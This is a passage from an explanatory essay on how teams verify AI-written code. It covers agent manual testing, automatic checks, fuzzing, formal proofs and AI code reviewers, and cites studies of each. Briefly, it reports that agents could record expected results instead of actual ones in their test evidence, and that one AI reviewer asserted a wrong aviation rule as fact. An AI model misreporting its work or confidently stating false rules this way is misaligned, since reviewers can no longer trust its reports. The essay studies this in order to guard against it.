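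However, random sampling is a slow way to find a particular defect. Suppose one cancellation in 50 falls exactly 14 days before arrival. Sixty random cancellations have a 70% chance of including at least one of these, while a tester who tries the limit on purpose needs only one test. But deliberate tests can't support the $3/n$ bound, because they aren't a random sample. For a tester with a couple of hours, hunting for defects usually makes more sense than trying to prove a low failure rate.

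### Agents that test by hand

An agent can use a program much as a person does, as often as needed. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison tells his agents to run new code directly, send requests to web services, and look at screenshots of pages opened in a real browser. He says this often reveals problems that the automated tests missed. He then has the agent write a test that fails because of the problem and fix the code until the test passes, which makes the check permanent.

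Antirez, who created the Redis database, gives an agent a written list of checks to carry out before each release. The agent first reads the changes and works out what they could have broken, so it can concentrate on those areas. For a program that runs AI models, the list includes running one model across two laptops and checking that nothing has become slower. For a new Redis feature, antirez had an agent build a large application, set up a realistic production environment and simulate days of use by many people. Much of this was manual work that teams used to skip for lack of time, and the testing covers some of the load and rare conditions that one person can't reproduce. He has the impression that this approach could raise the quality of releases, but gives no measurements.

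*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) found that models that used a browser more while building their applications tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across 16 models. Better models may test more, so this doesn't show that testing caused the higher scores.

Agents find it harder to recognise a failure than to reach it. In *GUITestScape*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 508 defects from the bug reports of 61 Android apps and gave AI systems tasks that led towards the defects without mentioning them. On average, the coding agents reached the right part of the app for 94% of the defects, triggered 86% and reported only 51%. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, reported 57%. Agents sometimes mistook a real defect for their own mistake and carried on.

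The agents did worst when they had to judge whether the result of a task was right for that particular app. Codex with GPT-6 Astra reported 45% of these defects, compared with 65% of the garbled text and broken images. Chen and colleagues then gave three weaker systems separate modules for comparing what happened in the app with written criteria. One of them, Seed-1.8, went from reporting 41% of the defects to 71%. Anthropic similarly separated the agent that builds an application from the one that evaluates it, and had to develop explicit criteria before the evaluator's judgements became reliable.

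Agents are also poor at working out what to check. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write and carry out checklists for AI-built web applications. The models' lists covered about 80% of the ordinary functions that human testers had listed, but only about half of the unstated rules, such as that two people can't reserve the same meeting room at the same time. The best model found a third of the defects, and about three quarters of its reports were wrong. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Still, half an hour writing business rules for an agent to test is likely to give more assurance than half an hour clicking through pages the agent could open itself.

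### Recordings, and what a person still has to confirm

An agent can attach evidence of its testing to a pull request. Meiklejohn describes how agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, start the application on their own virtual computers, use the new feature and record a video. He thinks a reviewer can learn more from thirty seconds of video than from a 200-line test, and a product manager who can't read code can judge the video too. Willison likewise asks people to submit a screen recording, or a list of commands with their output, as proof that a change works.

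An agent could also write down the expected result instead of the actual one. To discourage this, Willison built a tool called Showboat, which runs each command itself and saves the output in a document alongside the agent's notes and screenshots. This makes it harder to invent a result, but the agent still chooses which commands to run. For example, a genuine recording of a refund thirty days ahead doesn't show what happens on the fourteenth day.

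A reviewer therefore has to confirm personally that the recording shows the version the team is about to merge, that it follows the task to its end, and that the result matches the original request. Meiklejohn points out that a screenshot of his attendance button would have looked fine, and that the reviewer needed to see the post appear in the feed. For the refund change, the reviewer needs to see the refund in the payment service's records and the email in the mailbox.

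The reviewer should also repeat some of the steps. If an agent supplies ten recordings and one is misleading, a reviewer who repeats two at random has only a 20% chance of picking the misleading one. Ten minutes is better spent repeating the two that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

AI judges can't yet fully replace a person using the software. Tran and colleagues had different AI models evaluate the same applications, and pairs of evaluators agreed on between 32% and 94% of steps. Vals AI now has a second model compare each reported failure with the saved screenshots before counting it. That removes false alarms, but the second model doesn't review passed checks, so it can't catch failures the first one missed.

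Even a truthful recording shows only that one feature worked once. In Meiklejohn's app, 24% of all commits are fixes, and one fix, for clicks in comment forms, stopped people from opening search results. He wants recordings of the new feature and automated tests that check whether old features still work.

### Watching the software after release

After release, customers supply the random sample of real use that testers struggle to imitate. Suppose the company uses a feature flag, a switch that enables new code for only some users, to turn on refunds for a small share of its customers first. After 150 cancellations, a defect that affects one cancellation in 50 has a 95% chance of having occurred at least once. This takes no manual testing, but on average three customers would lose their refund to such a defect.

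Monitoring catches a failure only if it leaves a sign that somebody is looking for. A crash raises the error rate, and an overloaded server responds slowly. The unsent email does neither, but a daily comparison of refunds with confirmation emails would expose it. When a user cancels a stranger's holiday, it looks like any other cancellation. An alert for cancellations by someone other than the booking's owner would catch it, but a developer who thought of that alert would probably have thought of the permission check too.

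Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, told LeadDev that slow declines in quality are especially hard to spot. She cited a period when Anthropic accidentally served worse answers from its models. Response times and error rates looked normal, and the problem showed up only in customer satisfaction and in how many messages people needed to get what they wanted.

Monitoring also takes human time. In the New Relic survey, engineers responsible for keeping systems running reported spending up to a third of their week sorting out and repairing AI-written code that had reached production unchecked. New Relic has an interest in this result, but skipping an hour of checking before release can lead to more than an hour of repairs afterwards. If the risk is a misplaced button, a team can reasonably release the change to a few users and watch. The tester should try cases that could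 send money to the wrong person or delete bookings before any customer can, because turning the feature off stops further harm but doesn't undo what has already happened.

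## Automatic checks on every change

A manual test checks only one version of the program. If a tester confirms that users can't cancel a stranger's booking, and an agent later rewrites the login code, someone has to test it again. An automatic check repeats the test on every change, so its assurance per hour depends heavily on how many changes it runs on.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a person needs $h$ hours to look for one kind of defect in each change. Someone could instead spend $B$ hours building an automatic check that finds the same defects. The check needs $m$ hours of upkeep per change on average. In a share $f$ of changes it also raises a false alarm, and someone spends $a$ hours finding out that nothing is wrong. The check has paid for itself after

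$$N^* = \frac{B}{h - m - fa}$$

changes. If upkeep and false alarms take as long as the manual work, it never does.

The numbers in this example for the cottage company are invented. Trying out the permission rules by hand takes ten minutes per change. An automatic check takes three hours to build and one minute of upkeep per change, and each false alarm takes 20 minutes. If 5% of changes set off a false alarm, the check takes an average of two minutes per change and saves enough time to make up for building it after 23 changes. At 40% that takes 180 changes, and at 45% the check never saves any time.

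Suppose also that one change in 500 breaks a permission rule, that each such fault costs $50,000 if missed, and that each method catches 60% of these faults. Each method then prevents an expected $60 of harm per change.

| Number of changes | By hand: hours | By hand: harm removed per hour | Automatic, 5% false alarms: hours | Automatic: harm removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | $360 | 3.3 | $180 |
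| 200 | 33 | $360 | 9.7 | $1,240 |
| 2,000 | 333 | $360 | 70 | $1,720 |

The automatic check does worse than the person over ten changes but nearly five times better over 2,000. Its return can never exceed $1,800 an hour, because every change still takes two minutes. Over 2,000 changes, building the check takes three hours and false alarms take 33. If an extra hour at the start halved the false alarms, it would save almost 17 hours later.

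Agents can write the check, which lowers $B$, and they produce more changes for it to run on. But more changes mean more false alarms. Anthropic's shared codebase took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. A check that wrongly stopped one change in a thousand there would raise 30 false alarms a day, which would take people ten hours to clear up at 20 minutes each.

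All this assumes that the check finds what a person would find, which depends on the kind of check.

### Type checkers, static analysis and regression tests

A type checker takes almost no human time per change, but it would accept the wrong refund deadline, because "14 or more" and "more than 14" are both valid comparisons of numbers. A team can design its types to catch more mistakes. For example, the refund routine could accept only an "owned booking", a type of value that only the permission check can produce. If an agent omits the permission check, the type checker rejects the code.

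The programming language Rust similarly uses types to prevent memory faults. IBTimes UK's *The Other Half of the AI Boom* explains that the safe form of the language rules out some notorious ones, such as using memory that the program has already freed. But the checker can have defects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes one that let the Rust compiler accept safe code that used freed memory.

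Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag suspicious patterns. One tool might report that nothing calls the routine that sends refund emails, unless the agent's own test calls it and the tool counts that as a use. A duplicate-code detector might find the second currency conversion if the two routines look alike. Teams can also add their own rules, such as requiring every routine that changes a booking to call the permission check. None of these tools has the company's refund policy to check against, and because they work from patterns, they can flag code that is fine.

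Regression tests are existing tests that run again on each change to catch anything that used to work and no longer does. They protect only behaviour that somebody has already tested. Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes regression testing at Centaur, a chip designer where Luu worked for a decade. Engineers kept every test that had found a bug, and the full suite eventually took three months to run. Before submitting a change, they ran only a selection that took about ten minutes. Centaur used about 20% of its roughly 1,000 test machines for old tests and 80% for generating and running new ones. Luu argues that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test repeated a thousand times.

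### Property-based tests and fuzzing

A property-based test checks a rule that must hold for every input, using inputs generated by a tool, whereas an ordinary test checks one input against its expected result. For the refund change, the rules could be that a customer who cancels at least 14 days ahead gets the full price back, that nobody can cancel another customer's booking, and that every refund produces one email.

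The tool then runs the refund code hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a random price, arrival date, cancellation time and logged-in customer, and checks the rules after each run. If it picks the customer independently of the booking, it will find the missing permission check almost immediately. The wrong deadline takes longer to find. If the tool is equally likely to pick any number of days ahead from 0 to 365, the chance of trying day 14 is 24% in 100 attempts and 94% in 1,000. A person who knows that limits are risky can tell the tool to try values near 14 more often.

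Randomly generated failures often include irrelevant details, so the tool simplifies them, which programmers call shrinking. Suppose the first failure is a nine-night stay costing $1,283.47, with arrival on 2 August and cancellation on 19 July at 16:42. The tool tries one night, then a price of $1, then a cancellation at midnight, and the failure remains each time. When it tries 13 or 15 days before arrival, the failure disappears, so it goes back to 14. The tool then reports a one-night stay for $1, cancelled 14 days before arrival, which makes the cause fairly obvious.

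Fuzzing also feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, usually to make it crash or misuse memory. A common kind of fuzzer starts with a few valid files, alters them at random and records which parts of the program each one reaches. It keeps the files that reach new code and alters those next. Fuzzers take little work to set up because no one has to write down the correct output, but they usually miss bugs that don't cause a crash or memory error, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

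Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested AI methods on 21 known logic bugs in established software such as the database SQLite. Claude Mythos 5 found none of them with a fuzzer. It found one when told which rule each bug broke.

Fuzzers can also search for inputs that break a stated rule. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system that writes the rules into the program as assertions and rewards the fuzzer for getting closer to violating one. On two security benchmarks, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents. The two results concern different bugs, so the choice of target could explain much of the gap.

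Luu has repeatedly compared fuzzing with asking an AI model to find bugs, and says that fuzzing usually finds more bugs, finds them sooner and raises fewer false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, however, a model that reviewed the code found far more bugs than one with a fuzzer. Luu's account is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison. But the libraries Anthropic tested are mature, and developers have probably already found most of the bugs that fuzzing can catch in them. For a company's own code, which nobody has fuzzed before, Luu's result seems the better guide.

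People don't always have to read the fuzzer. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, the writer had an AI model build a fuzzer for compilers and never read its code. The model changed the fuzzer after each discovery to avoid finding the same bug again, and often spent an hour or more simplifying a failure. Anyone can confirm such a failure by running the simplified test case. A clean result from an unread fuzzer gives much less assurance, because the fuzzer may have tried only easy inputs. Luu finds that fuzzers written by AI models often turn up serious bugs within minutes but miss cases that even a hasty human tester would have included.

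False alarms still take up reviewers' time. When Anthropic had an agent write property-based tests for popular Python libraries, it reported hundreds of possible bugs. Staff carefully reviewed each one to avoid sending false reports to the libraries' maintainers. An agent that writes its own rules for how code should behave can get a rule wrong, and correct code will then fail the test.

### An experiment with testing instructions

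In 2026, Luu tested whether it is enough to tell an agent to use a good technique. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding tool wrote a Rust program for Zstd, a compression format with a detailed public specification. Of the 30 conditions, 26 used short instructions, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use Lean 4", a tool for formal proofs. One of these 26 gave no testing instruction, and another was the joke instruction "Make no mistakes". The other four conditions used longer instruction files, known as skills. Luu ran each condition 160 times, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting, and counted how many programs passed every hidden test.

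No condition did much better than the others. Agents without a testing instruction did better than agents in 21 of the other 29 conditions. One of the eight conditions that scored higher was "Make no mistakes", which had no visible effect on how the agents worked, and this suggests that some of the ranking is chance. If about half of the programs passed, the margin of error on the difference between any two conditions would be about 11 percentage points with 160 runs per condition.

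A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored best. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings of the specification before coding, and to choose test inputs that would give different results under each reading. The next two conditions both had agents use proptest, a property-based testing library whose shrinking sometimes helped. Test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code it covers, scored below average even though the agents wrote about twice as many tests.

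Most agents used the techniques superficially. Of the 160 agents that received the fuzzing instruction, only ten generated random but well-formed data, and five of those found real bugs. The other 150 mostly sent in garbage that the program rejected. Agents that had to compare two implementations tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both. Some agents using a proof tool proved that a statement follows from itself. Zstd requires reversing the order of some data, which agents often forgot. Their tests missed this because the test data read the same in both directions.

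In Luu's experience, agents test much better after a person looks at their first attempt and types a few more sentences, but the experiment did not measure this. It also covered only one model and mainly one task. The practical lesson for a reviewer is to spend the time naming the risky parts and the inputs worth trying, since an agent told only the name of a technique often won't use it properly.

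### Comparison with a reference program

Rules and expected results take time to write. If another program already does the same job, a tool can instead run both on the same inputs and report any differences. Programmers call this differential testing. It works well for a refactor because the old version can act as the reference. If the cottage company reorganises its price calculations, it can run 10,000 past bookings through the old and new code overnight, and a person only needs to look at the differences.

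The startup Asari AI used this method to translate four C libraries into Rust, according to an admiring profile in IBTimes UK. Its agents translated each library's tests first and then the library itself. They ran the original and the translation, compared every value, and accepted the translation only when the two matched. People decided a handful of ambiguous points per library. The agents also found and fixed old bugs in the originals, so when the two versions differ, someone has to decide which one is wrong.

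The comparison also misses any defect that both programs share, as when Luu's agents wrote the same code twice. It covers only behaviour the reference program already has. The cottage company's refunds are new, so comparing them with the old system can't show whether they are right, but a comparison can show whether ordinary bookings still work.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input, while even a million generated inputs are only a sample. Someone writes a specification as a mathematical statement about the program, and a person or an AI model writes the proof. A small, trusted program called a proof checker then verifies each step, so nobody needs to read a proof that it accepts.

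People used to consider such proofs too expensive for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), proving that the CompCert compiler translates C correctly took about three person-years. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months.

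Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind, which Anthropic ran with the verification company Theorem and announced in October 2026. The researchers used 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. People had written most of this code long before the project, so the results concern AI-written proofs, not AI-written programs.

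Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test feeds many inputs to one entry point of a library and checks for crashes. The matching specification is that no input below 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory fault or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees hold for 239 entry points within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Claude proved the specifications for the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug could not invalidate them.

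*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totalling about 180 million lines. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need 450,000 hours to read them. Rocq, an existing proof checker, verified them instead.

When a proof failed because of a bug in the library, Claude fixed the bug and proved the corrected version. It found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to hit that combination.

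People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the right one. For example, an image decoder that returns a black square for every picture would satisfy a no-crash specification. The Anthropic proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, where timing faults that testers struggle to trigger by hand often occur.

A statement can look stronger than a no-crash rule and still allow useless programs. In lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified, one of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that never changes the data. The library has further proofs about the compression format, but a reviewer who saw only this theorem could easily approve a program that doesn't compress anything.

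*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test of lean-zip using an agent and several fuzzers. In about 105 million runs, they found no memory faults in the verified code. They did find two defects in code the proofs didn't cover. A 156-byte file could crash the part that reads archive headers, and there was a memory fault in the runtime of Lean, the proof language, which every program written in Lean relies on.

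A proof may also cover a model of the program rather than the program itself. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in 2025 and covered a simplified model of the rules. The company thinks agents could now do most of that work. Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which AI model produced a reply, exists as a research paper, a formal description in Lean and the code that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't promise the three agree, and that someone has to compare them by hand.

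So the human work moves from the code to the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this argument for Runtime Verification, which sells such work and could gain from it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification firm Proofcraft warn, in Inc. Russia's report, that developers may feel falsely secure if an AI writes the specification as well. The warning deserves attention because programmers in the earlier experiment recognised only about half of the wrong assertions. Even a two-line formal rule for refunds could count the 14 days wrongly.

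### A project whose author doesn't read the code

If checks are thorough enough, people might not have to read the code. Aaron Stannard makes a limited version of this argument in *Software 2.0*, using the example of a program he maintains with agents and rarely reviews.

The program, ShellSyntaxTree, parses bash and PowerShell commands, and thousands of installations rely on it. Another of Stannard's projects, an AI assistant called Netclaw, depends on it for security. Netclaw asks its user before running a command unless the command matches a pattern the user has already approved, such as `git pull`. ShellSyntaxTree works out which pattern a command fits. If it makes a mistake, Netclaw may ask again about a command the user has already approved, or run one the user never approved.

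Stannard writes specifications, collects examples from Netclaw's logs and sets up the tests. Agents write the rest, and one had been working unattended for about two and a half days when he described the project. He gives three conditions that make this possible.

- The job is narrow. The program only describes how a command is built and does not judge whether it is safe. If a command is too complicated to analyse, the program is allowed to give up and report that.
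- Checking is cheap. Thousands of commands with known correct results run in under a minute, and every change has to pass all of them.
- Failures come back quickly. Stannard also owns Netclaw, so he tries new versions there first. He needs a day or two to analyse new failures, and adds them to the tests.

He reports that new versions sometimes break things, and that the process has made the program steadily more reliable. He doesn't give the most important number, which is how many commands were wrongly approved. His feedback may also be lopsided, because a user notices an unnecessary question straight away but may never notice that Netclaw didn't ask. The thousands of passing commands don't bound the failure rate either, because the agents kept working until those commands passed. If somebody carefully checked the results for 3,000 fresh commands from the logs and found no mistakes, the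 $3/n$ bound would put the failure rate on similar commands at no more than about 0.1%. That bound would still not cover commands that an attacker designs to confuse the program.

Centaur has a stronger record, although people wrote its code. Luu says that its engineers did not review code by default and that the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It had about 20 test engineers for 20 designers, and it paused feature work about a tenth of the time to look for bugs. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the total effort. One or two engineers sorted through new failures, rejecting false alarms and correcting the test generators. Leaving code unread mostly shifted human time to these checks.

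A processor also has an unusually clear standard of correctness, because its instructions have defined results. Luu has often heard this objection and replies that the approach worked for every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit. He gives no defect rates for those cases.

Stannard thinks people should still read most AI-written code, because ordinary applications handle user data, secrets and connections to other systems, which take a lot of effort to check. He reviews even ShellSyntaxTree to check that other programmers can understand and use it.

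### Software without a clear standard

In Anthropic's tests on 21 known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found far more of them when the researchers gave it the rule that each bug broke. With only the source code, it found 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. With the rule as well, it found 20 by review and 21 by trying to write a proof.

Newer models can find bugs with less help. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs from the code alone. Some models may have memorized the bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model could recall. So an agent can increasingly work out for itself what a compression library or a database should do.

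The refund rule is different because the code contains only the agent's mistaken version of it. The company has to supply the correct rule, and then checking the deadline is as easy as checking one of Stannard's commands.

Exact rules can check only part of what most software must do. The cottage company can write rules about refunds, permissions and emails and check them on every change, but it can't write one for whether customers understand the cancellation page. Stannard suggests starting with simple rules that many applications share, for example that every link in the application and its emails works for a logged-in user. Neither the company's own rules nor these shared ones would catch the duplicated currency conversion.

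In the invented figures for the refund change, the wrong deadline, the missing permission check and the unsent email account for about 97% of the expected harm, and a team could write an automatic check for each. That percentage makes automatic checks look better than they are, because the figures include only flaws that somebody has already thought of. They leave out, for example, the case of a family that wants to shorten its stay by one night.

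## AI reviewers

An AI reviewer examines each change afresh, so it can point out problems that nobody anticipated, while an automatic check finds only the mistakes that somebody wrote a rule for. An AI review can cost less than ten cents, but AI reviewers also miss defects and raise false alarms.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

A review usually starts when someone opens a pull request. The model receives the diff, the title and the description. Some set-ups also let it search a copy of the whole project and run the code in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer. In the cottage example, the diff and the original request are enough to reveal the wrong refund deadline, but not the unsent email.

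An AI reviewer comments on particular lines, gives a verdict on the whole change, or both, and a team can let the verdict block the merge. Someone still has to judge whether each comment is right and worth acting on, and look for what the reviewer missed.

AI reviewers often don't run the code even when they are allowed to. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers in sandboxes. The best one, Claude Opus 5, ran code in 9.7% of its steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.9%. Both spent most of their steps reading and searching.

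### How many known bugs they find

Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark for AI reviewers, from bugs that people had confirmed by fixing them. Reviewers noticed some of these bugs before the merge, and others were missed in review and fixed later. Many other benchmarks treat human reviewers' comments as the right answers, which penalises a model for a valid point that the humans missed. CRBugBench has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from private projects at one large company.

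Each AI reviewer received a pull request as it stood at the time and was not told that it contained a bug. The reviewer ranked its findings by severity, and a panel of three AI models judged whether any of the top five described the known bug. On the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that people had caught before the merge and, more impressively, 64.2% of those that the projects' own reviews had let through. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

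The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the other comments were worth reading. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private projects, where more of the bugs couldn't be recognised from the diff alone. The models can't have seen this code in training, so these results may be a better guide to performance on a company's own software. AI reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required connecting distant parts of a program. Some trusted a misleading description or code comment, as human readers do.

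A team can improve the results cheaply by prompting the reviewer to explore the project more, which raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents at once raised detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

### Rejecting wrong code that passes its tests

An AI reviewer that blocks changes has to decide whether each change is correct, which is harder than including the right bug in a list of five. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this in November 2026 on 90 patches (small changes that fix a reported issue) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later recheck of every label.

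Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers had the issue and the whole project, and could write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters.

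| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
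| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Higher effort helped, though for Opus nearly all of the gain came between low and medium. Going from medium to high caught one more wrong patch and added $2.30 in fees across the 90 reviews. At $100 an hour, $2.30 buys about 80 seconds of a developer's time, so a team short of human hours has little reason to choose a lower effort setting. However, a difference of one patch could easily be chance. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses only for Opus, so the comparisons for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory.

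The stricter tests may have checked for behaviour that the issues didn't require. An AI model later judged that the issue required the behaviour checked by the failing test for only six of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the issue didn't require it for 32 and was unclear for 14, and the other three patches had no failing test. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of the six. That suggests AI reviewers catch plain violations of a request much more often than the table implies, but six patches are too few to estimate how often. Opus could also reproduce much of Django's official fixes from memory, and the reviews that drew on such memories accepted wrong patches more often. A company's private code would have no published fix to remember. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, which builds this kind of review gate, although the results do little to promote it.

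Across the nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and 111 of those reviews described the defect that made the patch wrong. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of those reviews. In such cases the reviewer may have judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong, which would sometimes have been a fair reading.

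The comments on an approved change are therefore worth reading. The models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%). If a person had read the feedback on every accepted patch and recognised each defect it named, the total would have been 316 (64%). That is an upper limit, because the person would also have had to ignore the harmless remarks, and the researchers didn't count how many of those the models made about correct patches.

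### What people do with the comments

On GitHub, people don't act on most AI suggestions. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. They counted suggested code as adopted if a later commit moved the same lines closer to the suggestion and the change stayed in the merged program. People adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. The gap was about as wide for suggestions about defects (16.7% compared with 53.7%).

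A suggestion can be right and still not be adopted. Developers may find it easier to ignore a bot than a colleague, and 85% to 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment. Human reviewers were also more selective, proposing code in about a fifth of their conversations, compared with more than half for AI reviewers. But unadopted suggestions still take time to judge. If each suggestion takes two minutes and people judge every one, they spend about 12 minutes for each AI suggestion they adopt and three and a half for each human one. Adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones.

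An AI reviewer may not reduce maintainers' workload. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who had started using GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer with 1,902 who hadn't, following them monthly from March 2024 to February 2026. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Contributors at first submitted more changes of their own, but this increase faded within months. The number of changes they submitted eventually fell below the comparison group's level, while changes from bot accounts kept increasing.

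Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, while those from bots merged more slowly. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as updating a library, so we can learn little from this about pull requests from coding agents. Maintainers chose when to adopt Copilot, and may have done so because their projects were getting busier. The researchers counted comments and pull requests, not hours.

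In late 2024, Meta built a tool that turned a reviewer's comment into a patch, so that the engineer who wrote the code wouldn't have to write the fix. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which was randomised and ran for five weeks with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review when the tool was on, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer actively looking at them. Reviewers had felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as their colleague's code, even though nobody had asked them to.

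The team then collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view and kept them visible to the author. In a second trial the differences shrank to 0.4% and 1.2%, neither statistically significant. Authors applied about the same share of the patches as before, 10.5% compared with 10.7%, so the extra time reviewers had spent apparently hadn't helped. The model is old, but any tool that shows reviewers more material can take up more of their time, however good the material is.

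Showing reviewers an AI review can also change where they look. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. The developers also saved no time and felt no more confident.

### Unwritten rules and missing content

Human and AI reviewers differ most when the code contains no clue to the right answer. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function, which calculated how much spare fuel an aircraft must carry, gave jets a 45-minute reserve and piston aircraft 30 minutes, when the rule is the reverse. Four AI reviewers checked each of five such functions five times, without a specification.

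| Convention that the bug broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Boundary of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
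| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In all five runs, Claude asserted that the fuel bug's swapped values were the official rule, which is worse than overlooking the bug. Five bugs can't support a general detection rate, and Zietsman presents the results as only a rough indication. In an earlier experiment with textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error, Claude found all five bugs in every run, so the difficulty lay in knowing the convention.

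Writing the convention down removes much of that difficulty. In the experiment between these two, the functions' descriptions originally stated the right rule, so the reviewer could compare the code with it, and Zietsman had to rewrite them and start again. Tests written from the conventions caught every bug, although Zietsman knew what the bugs were when writing them. An AI reviewer for the cottage company may well know without being told that customers shouldn't cancel strangers' bookings, but not how the company counts the 14 days.

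AI reviewers also did badly on text that no test can check. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which tell agents how to work in a project. They collected 1,912 valid concerns people had raised in 446 pull requests, then had three AI reviewers examine the same changes with access to the whole project. Codex found 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%.

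The scoring was strict: an AI review got credit only for raising the same concern in the same direction, and none for other valid points. The results also don't carry over to ordinary code, where CRBugBench shows that AI reviewers find far more. But they do show which kinds of concern the AI reviewers missed. About a quarter of the human comments pointed out that something was missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments, and the best AI reviewer raised 27 of the 648 concerns of that kind. AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting than people did. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI both reviewed an AI-written instruction file, the AI missed at least one concern that the person raised.

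### A reviewer from the same family as the author

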